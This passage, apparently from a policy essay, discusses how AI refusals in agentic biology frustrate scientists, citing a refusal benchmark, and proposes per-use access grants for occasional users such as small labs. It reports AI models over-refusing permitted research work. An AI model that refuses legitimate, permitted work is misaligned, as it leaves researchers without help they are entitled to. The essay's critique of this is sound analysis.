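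Many people who run into these barriers will do without or use an open model. LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* quotes Patrick Boyle, a bioengineer at American Wetware who helped write the benchmark, on using frontier AI for bioengineering in May 2026: "my daily experience is one of frustration." Boyle's employer could at least apply for access, but developers' figures will not include frustrated scientists who can't apply.

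Per-use grants could make access easier or harder for these groups. If a developer added them to the present approval process, a small laboratory would spend the 40 hours and then fill in a form for every task. But a developer could also offer them as a simpler alternative to that process. A scientist who needs one restricted design task a year presents much less risk than a company with unlimited access, so the developer could check that person's identity and that one task without reviewing the whole organization's security. The federal explosives permit with six coupons is a similar option for occasional users. The retired virologist might get 50 designs for a named protein, with a former colleague at a university confirming that the project is real.
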